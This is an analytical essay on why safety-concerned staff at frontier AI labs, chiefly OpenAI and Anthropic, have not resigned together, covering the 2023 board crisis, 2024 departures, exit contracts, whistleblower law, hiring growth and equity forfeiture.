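In their first statement, the directors cited Altman's lack of candour and the company's mission, but mentioned no dangerous model or skipped test. Shear wrote on X on 20 November that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. His remark deserves less weight than it usually receives, since he had held the job for only hours and had not yet seen the board's evidence, which he would soon demand under threat of resignation. But the board had appointed him, and he had no reason to hide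 a safety motive that would have made it look better.

Two of the new directors then chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. They also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never released a full report, which disappointed many employees, and Altman was running the company again when it published the summary. The summary is therefore weak evidence about Altman's honesty, but its account of the board's motive agrees with what the old directors had said.

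Toner gave a fuller account after she left the board. In May 2024 she said that Altman had withheld information from the directors, for example about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In testimony played at the 2026 trial, she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour that concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

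Other witnesses at the trial linked that pattern to safety more directly. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. McCauley described a similar false assurance about GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

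Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Nadella, whose company had billions at stake, suspected jealousy among OpenAI's leaders. On the other side, Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats, and Musk, whose lawyers presented their testimony, owns a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity and did not settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

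The evidence suggests that the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, and that they thought he had misled them about safety, among other subjects. Distrust and concern about safety are hard to separate as motives here, because the board's job was to oversee a potentially dangerous technology, and it couldn't do that without trustworthy reports about safety reviews. But no witness said the board acted that Friday because of a particular model or danger.

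The staff knew almost none of this. The accusations about safety reviews became public only after the crisis, so the 747 signers were not rejecting a safety argument. The board might have kept some of them if it had said on the Friday that Altman had misled colleagues about a safety review. It would probably not have kept all the safety researchers, since Campbell feared Microsoft more than she distrusted Altman. The letter is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's staff did not care about safety in 2023.

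The episode weakened the board, whose job was to check the company. Nadella vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. He said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell told the court she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced. Employees who later had doubts about safety had fewer sympathetic directors to turn to, and many of those employees left individually in 2024.

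### What a safety exit would lack

Several conditions came together that week. A group of employees who wanted to leave over safety would have some of them, could create others, and would be unable to create a few.

| Condition | OpenAI, November 2023 | A joint exit over safety |
|---|---|---|
| A demand that anyone can check | Altman was either back in his job or he wasn't. | Staff and managers could argue for months over whether a lab had slowed down or tested enough. |
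| A deadline | The signers wrote "imminently", rivals were courting customers, and the share sale was due to close in early December. | The risk grows gradually, so waiting another month seems reasonable. |
| Signatures that colleagues can see | Staff watched the count rise within a day. | Organisers could copy this, but the first signers would expose themselves to managers who disagree. |
| An outside offer for everyone | Microsoft promised a job to every employee. | Rivals hire individuals and want them to build AI faster. |
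| Money on the same side | The share sale depended on the signers winning. | A pause would probably lower the value of the signers' own shares. |
| Support from the top | Murati and other executives signed. | Executives would be the people receiving the demand. |

Employees could arrange the first three in advance by agreeing on a specific event that would trigger an exit, choosing a date, and collecting signatures secretly until there were enough to publish together. None of that needs the company's consent or much money. It would take preparation, though, whereas in November 2023 the board created the demand and the urgency for them by firing a popular chief executive without a good explanation.

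Employees who demanded a pause would find it harder to get support from the top. The letter's organisers did not have to fear their managers, who were signing too. Their opponents were three outside directors with no shares and few allies in the company. Investors and OpenAI's biggest partner took the staff's side within days. The chief executive, the board and the investors would probably all oppose a demand for a pause. Some leaders might privately welcome it, but they would still have to answer to shareholders.

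The financial incentive to sign is the hardest condition to reproduce in an exit over safety. In November 2023, employees could support the letter and become richer. Employees who left together over safety would give up shares in order to make those shares less valuable, and they would forfeit more because shares later sold at much higher prices. A group might still leave if its members cared enough, as the founders of Anthropic may have done, but it could not count on the hundreds who signed in 2023 mainly to protect their savings.

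A safety exit would not need hundreds of people, however. If fifty people know how to run a lab's largest training runs, and each earns $5 million a year, an outside funder could match their pay for about $250 million a year. That is one per cent of what Microsoft thought it might have to spend on Altman and his team. A rich philanthropist, a government or a competing lab could afford it, but the competing lab would put the staff to work on its own models.

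## 2024: OpenAI's safety researchers leave one at a time

Within six months of the November 2023 letter, OpenAI was losing the researchers who studied the long-term dangers of its technology. They left one at a time, and none made a demand that colleagues could join.

### Who left

In May 2024, the blogger thezvi listed seven safety researchers in *OpenAI* who were known to have left in the previous six months. By late August, Goldman (2024) had named eight more in *Exodus at OpenAI*, bringing the total to fifteen.

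| Who | When | Reason given | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, researcher | February | None. Asked why, he said "no comment". | Signed a public letter in June |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April | He no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence. | Now leads the AI Futures Project |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, researcher | April | OpenAI fired him, reportedly for leaking. | Published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence |
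| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | May | He wanted to work on a project that mattered to him personally. | Co-founded a new AI company, Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, head of safety research with Sutskever | May | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". | Joined Anthropic |
| John Schulman, co-founder | August | He wanted to do more hands-on safety research. | Joined Anthropic |

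Saunders and Aschenbrenner belonged to the "superalignment" team, which Sutskever and Leike led. It was meant to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike resigned, although some members moved to other teams and continued similar work. Several lesser-known researchers who left also went to Anthropic.

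Their reasons differed. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety, while Schulman said a lack of support for safety research was not why he was leaving. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he couldn't speak for everyone, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. He said the fall from about 30 safety staff to about 16 had "not been like a coordinated thing" and described people "individually giving up".

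By his own account, he reached that point slowly. He was already thinking of leaving before the board fired Altman in November 2023. The removal of three safety-minded directors afterwards "sealed the deal", but he stayed another five months and later regretted not leaving sooner.

The November letter may also have made worried employees feel more alone than they were. Several signers had mixed feelings about Altman, but 97% of the company had publicly backed him, so a researcher judging from the list of signers in January 2024 would have underestimated how many colleagues might join a protest.

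### What a leaver had to sign

OpenAI's restrictions on departing staff were a simpler cause of part of the silence. They worked through a form of pay, units that entitled staff to a share of future profits. Staff could sell these units only in tender offers that the company arranged.

1. New employees signed papers saying that anyone who left must sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including the vested ones. A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims, so few people gave the line much thought.
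2. On leaving, they received a much longer contract. It banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and they could not even acknowledge that the ban existed. A non-solicitation clause, which normally stops a leaver from recruiting former colleagues, was also in it.
3. They had little time. In two cases that the news site Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, which made it hard to find a lawyer.
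4. If they refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, they could lose everything that had vested. One who refused and took legal advice then heard a different threat, that OpenAI could stop him from selling his units.

Most former employees signed, according to Vox extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox's reporter Kelsey Piper estimated that the equity subject to forfeiture was likely worth millions of dollars, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

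Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

The sum also affects joint action. In the earlier example of fifty researchers, each would lose $1 million by leaving, and leaving made sense if there was more than a one-in-four chance that the others would go too. If anyone who left and explained why also lost $2 million of vested equity, that chance would have to exceed three in four. Someone who left silently would lose nothing extra. The contract therefore did little to keep people at OpenAI, but it made it much more expensive to leave and explain why, which might have persuaded others to follow.

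### Exposure and reversal

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it.

That last claim soon looked doubtful. On 22 May Vox published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the company holding the staff's equity and gave it wide powers over that equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. In a message to staff that Vox also obtained and the blogger Hasnain reposted, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, which would be around the time Kokotajlo was refusing to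 sign.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the contract that same Wednesday. On Thursday OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ban "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

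Press coverage and angry questions from current staff led OpenAI to reverse itself in six days, without anyone threatening to quit. But OpenAI gave up little, since by its own account it had never carried out the threat in the clause, and keeping the clause would have frightened every employee with shares to sell.

### How much the secrecy explains

People join a protest more readily when they know that others share their reasons. Under the old exit contract, colleagues could learn that someone had left but not why. The clearest example is Saunders, who resigned in February without giving a reason. In June he signed a public warning under his own name, and in August he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California state senator to criticise OpenAI's lobbying. He spoke out only after the May reversal, which is what one would expect if the contracts were keeping people quiet, whether or not he had signed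 one.

Secrecy cannot be the main explanation, though. The provision dated from 2019, so it was already in place when Anthropic's founders left together in 2020 and when 747 people signed the letter of November 2023. It also restricted only people who had left. Members of the superalignment team saw one another regularly, and an exit contract they had not yet signed did not prevent them from agreeing to resign on the same day.

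The months after the reversal are a better test of the ban's effect. The eight researchers Goldman added to the list left after Sutskever and Leike, most or all of them once OpenAI had withdrawn the ban, but they still left separately. Schulman could speak freely about his reasons in August, and he did not urge anyone to follow him when he gave them.

Former employees were still bound by their promise on joining to keep company information confidential, as Kokotajlo was even after giving up his claim to the equity. They could now say that they distrusted OpenAI's leaders, but could not publish the test results or internal messages behind that distrust. This made it harder to convince journalists and the public, but should have mattered less to colleagues, many of whom could see the same material.

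### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the reversal, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Eight had already left their companies. Of the five who had not, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously and Neel Nanda of DeepMind signed by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

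The signers argued that AI companies knew things about the risks of their systems that they had little obligation to share, and that employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- to make or enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body
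- to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

None of these would have required a lab to slow down, test more or cancel anything. The signers also did not say they would leave if the companies refused. They were trying to make it safer to speak, which people would need before they could organise a joint protest, but they did not organise one themselves.

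OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also created a hotline for anonymous concerns, which met part of the second demand. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic but found little in the letter about what safe development would look like. The only specific complaint Kokotajlo had made to the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The article suggested that the confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges had so little detail. If so, the agreements kept the signers from showing the public why they needed permission to speak.

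The anonymous signatures suggest that some employees still feared OpenAI after it changed its contracts. The company had promised not to touch vested equity, but it could still dismiss employees who criticised it or pass them over for promotion, and four people were unwilling to take that risk.

### Whistleblower law by late 2026

When Kokotajlo resigned, most American whistleblower statutes protected private employees only if they reported a crime or a breach of regulations, and building a dangerous AI system was neither. California has since done more than any other state to protect AI whistleblowers, through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

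SB 53 bars employers from retaliating against any employee in California who reports that a developer has broken the act, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework. For warnings about dangers that break no law, it protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if the danger is catastrophic. That means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify.

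The institute found other gaps in the act. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, have no protection. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, even for the largest developers, which have revenue of more than $500 million, though an employee can also sue for damages. The act covers only companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and in January 2026 OpenAI and xAI were the only ones publicly known to have done so. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the protections that critics of the companies wanted.

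Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Part of the Illinois law may protect people who go to the press, because it doesn't specify who must receive a report. Staff whose contracts fall under EU law already have protection from retaliation and can write directly to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

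Congress has moved more slowly. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect anyone at an AI company who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without a fifty-victim threshold. In June 2026 two of the sponsors proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had still not finished in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

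In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Existing laws miss cases like this. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. Concerns like hers would also fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, however well founded.

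Even a strong law that protects people who take evidence to the authorities would not remove two obstacles to a joint exit: employees forfeit shares by resigning, and a worried employee doesn't know how many colleagues feel the same way. Under SB 53, a large developer must give monthly updates to an employee who made an internal report and brief its board every quarter, but it need not tell the rest of the staff that anyone has complained. Legal protection might make exits rarer, since people with a safe way to report a danger have less reason to leave over it.

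### Whether each departure weakened the next

A resignation removes someone who might have joined a later protest. When a lab's worried employees leave one by one, those who remain are fewer and may also be less alarmed or more patient, so it becomes harder to assemble a group large enough to matter. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's long-term safety staff shrank by almost half in a few months.

The group's shrinking can explain why a joint exit became less likely after the summer of 2024, but not why none had happened before. All thirty or so researchers were still at OpenAI when the year began, and they did not leave together then.

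Seven researchers left in the six months to late May and eight more in the next three, so the monthly rate more than doubled. The two lists come from different people, and journalists paid closer attention after Sutskever resigned, so the real increase was probably smaller. Still, the departures seem more likely to have prompted others than to have used up the supply of researchers willing to leave. A researcher who follows a former manager to Anthropic has a friend there and a job waiting, and gives up less than the manager did.

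The fifteen people who left OpenAI within about nine months outnumbered the eleven to thirteen who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2020 and 2021. At least one competitor, Anthropic, was glad to hire many of the fifteen. A shortage of people willing to leave, or of jobs for them, therefore can't explain why they didn't leave together. They had no common demand, and once Anthropic would hire them individually, they had little reason to wait for each other.

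The effect of their leaving also depended on where they went. A researcher who moves to a competitor may do better safety work there, as many of those who left believed they would. But OpenAI loses a critic, and the competitor becomes better able to build the same technology.

The group's thirty people made up about 4% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees in late 2023. Most of them studied the risks of future systems and did not run the products, so if they had all left at once, the company could have kept training and selling models, at least for a while. Their departure would have embarrassed OpenAI and damaged its research, but it would not have threatened the company's survival as the November 2023 letter did, so managers would have had much less reason to give way.

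Former employees did eventually act together after leaving. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to support part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Less than two weeks later, nine signed a letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's restructuring (Goldman 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Five people did both, so sixteen took part in all, including Kokotajlo. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that some of these former employees now worked at Anthropic. The letter's organisers replied that none of its nine signers from OpenAI did, but the spokesperson's remark shows how easily a company can dismiss criticism from people who have gone to a competitor.

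## 2023 to 2026: rapid hiring and the share of staff who joined for safety

In late 2023, OpenAI had about thirty long-term safety researchers, roughly 4% of its staff. By the summer of 2026 the company had grown almost sixfold, so the same number would have been less than 1%. Anthropic had grown even faster. This hiring may help explain why worried employees have not left together. If most new hires joined for reasons other than safety, the people willing to quit over it became a small minority.

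### How fast the labs grew

The headcounts below come mostly from the press. The Information published figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 and for OpenAI again in later years. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) drew on a blog post by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at the company from May 2024 to June 2025. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on OpenAI's hiring plans. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) took its numbers from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

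| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | The Information |
| May 2024 | about 1,000 | | Shibu |
| End of 2024 | | about 940 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-2025 | about 3,000 | | Shibu |
| November 2025 | more than 3,000 | | The Information |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | | Fortune |
| July 2026 | about 4,500 | | The Information |
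| 30 September 2026 | | about 5,300 | EconoTimes |

More than four in five of OpenAI's employees in July 2026 had joined since the letter of November 2023, even assuming that nobody left after it. French-Owen was in "the top 30% by tenure" after little more than a year, according to his post, quoted in Willison (2025). At Anthropic, more than four in five of the staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months.

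The Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 employees in 2026. The July headcount figure was no higher than the March one, so either hiring had fallen behind the plan or one of the figures was out of date.

Google DeepMind still had many more staff than either company in September 2025, according to *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI notes that DeepMind's count may leave out support staff who work elsewhere in Google, while OpenAI's includes its support staff, so the counts are not directly comparable. Part of DeepMind's growth also came from a merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, so many of its researchers never chose to join DeepMind.

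### Which jobs grew

Among the jobs the companies advertised, sales grew fastest. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted the open roles on the labs' websites in early March 2026. Sales and related roles had risen in a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's listings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Much of the increase in sales came from roles for technical staff who help customers use AI, which rose from 5% to 11% of listings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

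OpenAI's 21 openings for chip designers and related staff were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings. Based on each department's share, about 200 of those were in sales and about 50 in research.

Job listings are only a rough guide to who joins. One listing can produce ten hires or none, and labs probably recruit many well-known researchers privately, which would make research hiring look smaller than it is. DeepMind lists few sales jobs because Google's existing sales staff sell its models, so sales hiring has changed DeepMind's make-up less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

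### The dilution argument

People who joined OpenAI or Anthropic early chose a small company with an unusual mission, and at Anthropic most of them came from the AI safety community. Those who joined after ChatGPT made the industry famous could have come for the products, the prestige or the pay. If these later hires are less likely to quit over safety, each round of hiring lowers the share of staff who would.

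French-Owen's account of OpenAI fits this. He compared the early company to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, because OpenAI began as a group of scientists and tinkerers. By his account, they accidentally produced a hugely popular consumer app, and the company later set out to sell to governments and businesses as well. Each stage needed different kinds of people.

Pay may have had a similar effect. Anthropic linked a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 to its larger workforce, compared with a $510 million rise in cash pay. Stock-based pay appeals to people who expect the company to keep growing, and they have little reason to want it to slow down.

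The size of the effect depends on how many newcomers share the older staff's concerns. In a hypothetical lab with 770 employees, 300 would leave over safety if enough colleagues did the same. The lab then grows to 4,000, and a tenth of the 3,230 new hires would leave on the same condition. The number of people willing to leave rises from 300 to 623, but their share of the staff falls from 39% to 16%.

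| Hypothetical lab | Staff | Willing to leave | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hiring | 770 | 300 | 39% |
| After it, with a tenth of new hires willing | 4,000 | 623 | 16% |
| The same, but no new hires willing | 4,000 | 300 | 8% |
| A tenth of new hires willing, but half of the original 300 have resigned and the lab has replaced them | 4,000 | 488 | 12% |

The only real figure here is 770, OpenAI's headcount in November 2023. Nobody knows how many of those employees would have left over safety, and the true number may have been far below 300. With other starting figures, as long as the early staff stay and some newcomers are willing to leave over safety, the number of willing employees still rises while their share of staff falls.

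### When the number matters and when the share does

The number of people who leave matters more than their share of staff when a lab depends on a few people whose work others cannot do. If all fifty researchers in the earlier example leave, the largest training runs stop, whether the company also employs 100 salespeople or 3,000.

Growth in research staff matters. If fifty people do a lab's critical work and the lab trains fifty more to do it, a walkout by the original fifty leaves enough people to carry on and teach replacements. The relevant figure is therefore the share of that team who joined for safety, and a company-wide percentage could be very misleading. The low proportion of research openings suggests that critical teams have grown more slowly than the labs as a whole, but this is uncertain because the companies do not disclose who can run a training run.

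AI tools may be changing how many people a lab needs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. That could let a lab survive more departures. But the paper also found that human attention limited how much the agents could usefully do. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Such a lab might need fewer people but find it harder to lose any who supervise the agents.

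The company-wide share matters more when employees threaten the business as a whole, as OpenAI's did in 2023. If 300 of 770 people left, few departments could work normally. If 623 of 4,000 left, the lab would still have 3,377 employees, more than four times the original 770, and could probably keep its products running while it hired, so managers would have less reason to concede.

The share also affects what employees expect of each other. Suppose the willing staff are spread evenly through the hypothetical lab and everyone works in a team of ten. The chance that none of a worried employee's nine teammates would leave too is only about 1% before the hiring and about 22% afterwards. More people would then wrongly conclude they were alone, and, as the earlier example showed, a person who doubts the others will leave does better to stay.

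Worried employees are not spread evenly through a company. Safety researchers work together, so members of OpenAI's superalignment team could find allies on their own team no matter how many salespeople the company hired. Dilution would most affect a worried engineer on a product team, who might never meet those researchers in a company of 4,500.

### What is known about who joined

Outsiders have little direct evidence of why people join a lab. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, and put less weight on technical expertise and implementation. Neither quality shows whether someone is concerned about AI. Anthropic has also been filling a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior people. Experienced hires tend to have more savings and outside job offers, so this change may have made it easier for new staff to leave,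 whatever they think about safety.

Anthropic also hires some people specifically to prevent disasters. Axios' *Help wanted* (July 2026) described the company's search for specialists in catastrophic harms to test models before release, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. These recruits probably take the dangers seriously, but their job is to reduce them from inside the company, and those who believe in that work may be among the last to leave.

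Staff turnover suggests that employees sort themselves between labs. *#2 AI Labs*, a forum post that quotes an analysis of retention, gives the proportion of employees still at each company two years after joining:

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Some must have wanted a more careful employer, as several of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 did. Others may have wanted better pay or shares in a company that was growing faster. The retention figures cover only people who joined at least two years earlier, when Anthropic was much smaller, so they can't show whether its later recruits are as committed.

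A commenter on the forum post *Unions for AI safety?* pointed out that when people change labs for safety reasons, fewer worried staff remain at the other labs. The commenter also expected that if safety-minded people got a reputation for slowing a company down, hiring teams would begin to filter them out. That would further reduce the share of staff who worry about safety, although the commenter offered no evidence that any lab filters applicants this way.

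Another commenter, who had talked to a couple of people at the labs, doubted that most researchers had ever wanted to go slower than their bosses. Some had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too cautious. If so, the early staff were less committed to safety than the dilution argument assumes, and later hiring changed the workforce less than it suggests.

### Why hiring is not enough of an explanation

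The events of November 2023 are the hardest to explain with the dilution argument. OpenAI was still small then, and nearly all its staff signed the letter backing Altman, but they never made a joint threat over safety.

OpenAI's growth before the letter supports the dilution argument only slightly. The company had doubled from 375 people in February, so at least half of the staff had been there for less than ten months when the letter came out. But even if all 23 people who did not sign had joined before February, the great majority of staff who had been there that long must have signed.

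Rapid hiring also explains little about why safety researchers left OpenAI one at a time in 2024. The company had only about 1,000 employees that May, and hiring in other departments did not shrink the safety group.

Newcomers can be as worried as anyone, as Coxon's resignation after four months at Anthropic showed. The petition "Pacing the Frontier" gives a better idea of how many staff are worried. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that it had more than 1,100 signatures from staff at rival labs by late July. That is more people than OpenAI employed when its staff revolted in 2023. But even if every signer had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have been only about one in nine of the two companies' employees. The proportion who would resign is probably lower.

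Anthropic probably has the largest share of safety-minded staff of the big labs, yet no group has left it in protest. That makes it the strongest counterexample to the idea that a larger share would produce a joint exit. For employees who accept Anthropic's argument about setting a standard for rivals, concern about the risk is a reason to stay. Assuming that everyone who joined for safety would also leave over it therefore overestimates how many are ready to quit, especially where such employees are most common.

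## 2024 to 2026: what an employee gives up by leaving

Money is the simplest explanation for why worried employees stay. Frontier labs pay their staff largely in shares, and those who resign lose any they have not yet earned. Foreign employees who leave can also lose the right to live in the United States, and everyone who leaves loses access to the models and the people who make decisions about them.

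### From grant to cash

Employees usually turn a promise of shares into money in four steps.

1. **Grant.** The lab promises a new employee a fixed number of shares, usually a dollar amount divided by the current share price. Some grants are restricted stock units, which become shares at no cost to the employee. Others are options, which give the right to buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant.
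2. **Vesting.** The employee earns the shares by staying, typically over four years. Many companies add a "cliff", an initial period, traditionally a year, in which nothing vests. Someone who leaves keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.
3. **Tender offer.** While a company is private, staff can normally sell only when it arranges a sale. The company chooses the date, the price, who may take part and how much each person may sell.
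4. **Listing and lock-up.** After a stock market listing anyone can trade the shares, but staff must usually wait out a lock-up, a period in which they have agreed not to sell. American rules also impose a 90-day wait on many staff shares, though Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, a law firm's model text for prospectuses, describes a registration form that lets companies make shares from their staff plans available sooner.

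Resigning is expensive because employees forfeit their unvested equity. Tender offers and lock-ups mostly determine when people can sell equity that has already vested, whether they stay or leave.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab grants a researcher $2 million in shares over four years, about the size of a typical OpenAI package in 2023. After one year, the share price has quadrupled and the grant is worth $8 million. The researcher owns a quarter of it, worth $2 million, and would forfeit the other $6 million by leaving.

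| Time served | Forfeited if the price has not changed | If it has risen fourfold | If it has risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $1.5 million | $6 million | $15 million |
| Two years | $1 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Three years | $500,000 | $2 million | $5 million |

The rise in price also makes it harder for another employer to match the researcher's pay. The lab promised shares worth $500,000 a year, and those shares are now worth $2 million a year. A rival would have to offer a four-year grant of $8 million to match that.

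The forfeited $6 million is pay for three more years of work, so the cost of leaving depends on what the researcher does instead. A researcher who joins a rival on similar terms loses little, while one who thinks every lab is dangerous and moves to a university or charity loses nearly all of the $6 million.

A large enough grant prevents a joint exit even among researchers who trust each other completely. In the earlier example of fifty researchers, each would lose $1 million by leaving, and a joint exit was worth $4 million to each. If each would instead lose $6 million, even a researcher certain that the other 49 would leave would do better to stay. Leaving together would make sense only if each valued a change of course at more than $15 million, instead of the $10 million assumed in that example.

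### OpenAI's share sales and vesting rules

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average share-based pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, far more than other technology companies had paid shortly before going public. Pay varies widely, and a few researchers with very large packages raise the average considerably.

OpenAI's staff have had several chances to sell shares since the tender offer at an $86 billion valuation that Altman's dismissal nearly wrecked. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought about $1.5 billion of shares from them in late 2024. In October 2025 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so some eligible sellers probably kept shares they could have sold, which suggests that they expected the price to keep rising.

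Until mid-2024, leaving OpenAI could also make vested shares harder to sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in some earlier tender offers, OpenAI had let current staff sell up to $10 million each and former staff only $2 million. After the dispute over its exit contracts, OpenAI said it would treat both groups alike.

As competition for researchers grew, the company also cut its vesting cliff from a year to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December, according to the Journal, so that new hires could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. A new employee who becomes alarmed can now leave at any time without losing a whole first instalment. But continuous vesting doesn't give many people the same convenient date to leave, as a cliff or a tender offer does.

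Employee share sales suggest that money is not the main obstacle to leaving. Safety researchers began leaving OpenAI soon after the sale at the $86 billion valuation went through, but Kokotajlo, one of them, said he left because safety-minded directors had been removed. The much larger sale of October 2025 gave hundreds of people the means to leave, but no joint exit over safety followed in the next year.

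### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares before the company went public. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from employees who had worked there for at least two years. By June 2026 some had also sold some of their shares privately to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a copy of a Wired story.

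Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) used the final prospectus to value staff awards at $232.5 billion before tax and the cost of exercising the options, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The awards consisted of options on 1.77 billion shares, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units.

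The restricted stock units better indicate what employees would lose by leaving, because none of those counted had vested. At $83 a share, they were worth about $85 billion, or roughly $16 million per employee. Unvested options would add to that, but the prospectus doesn't separate them from vested ones.

Most employees would lose much less than $16 million. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) relayed Hill.com's estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 early ones held more than $100 million. If that is roughly right, the median employee held about $10 million, including both vested and unvested equity. The estimates are modelled because Anthropic publishes no breakdown by person.

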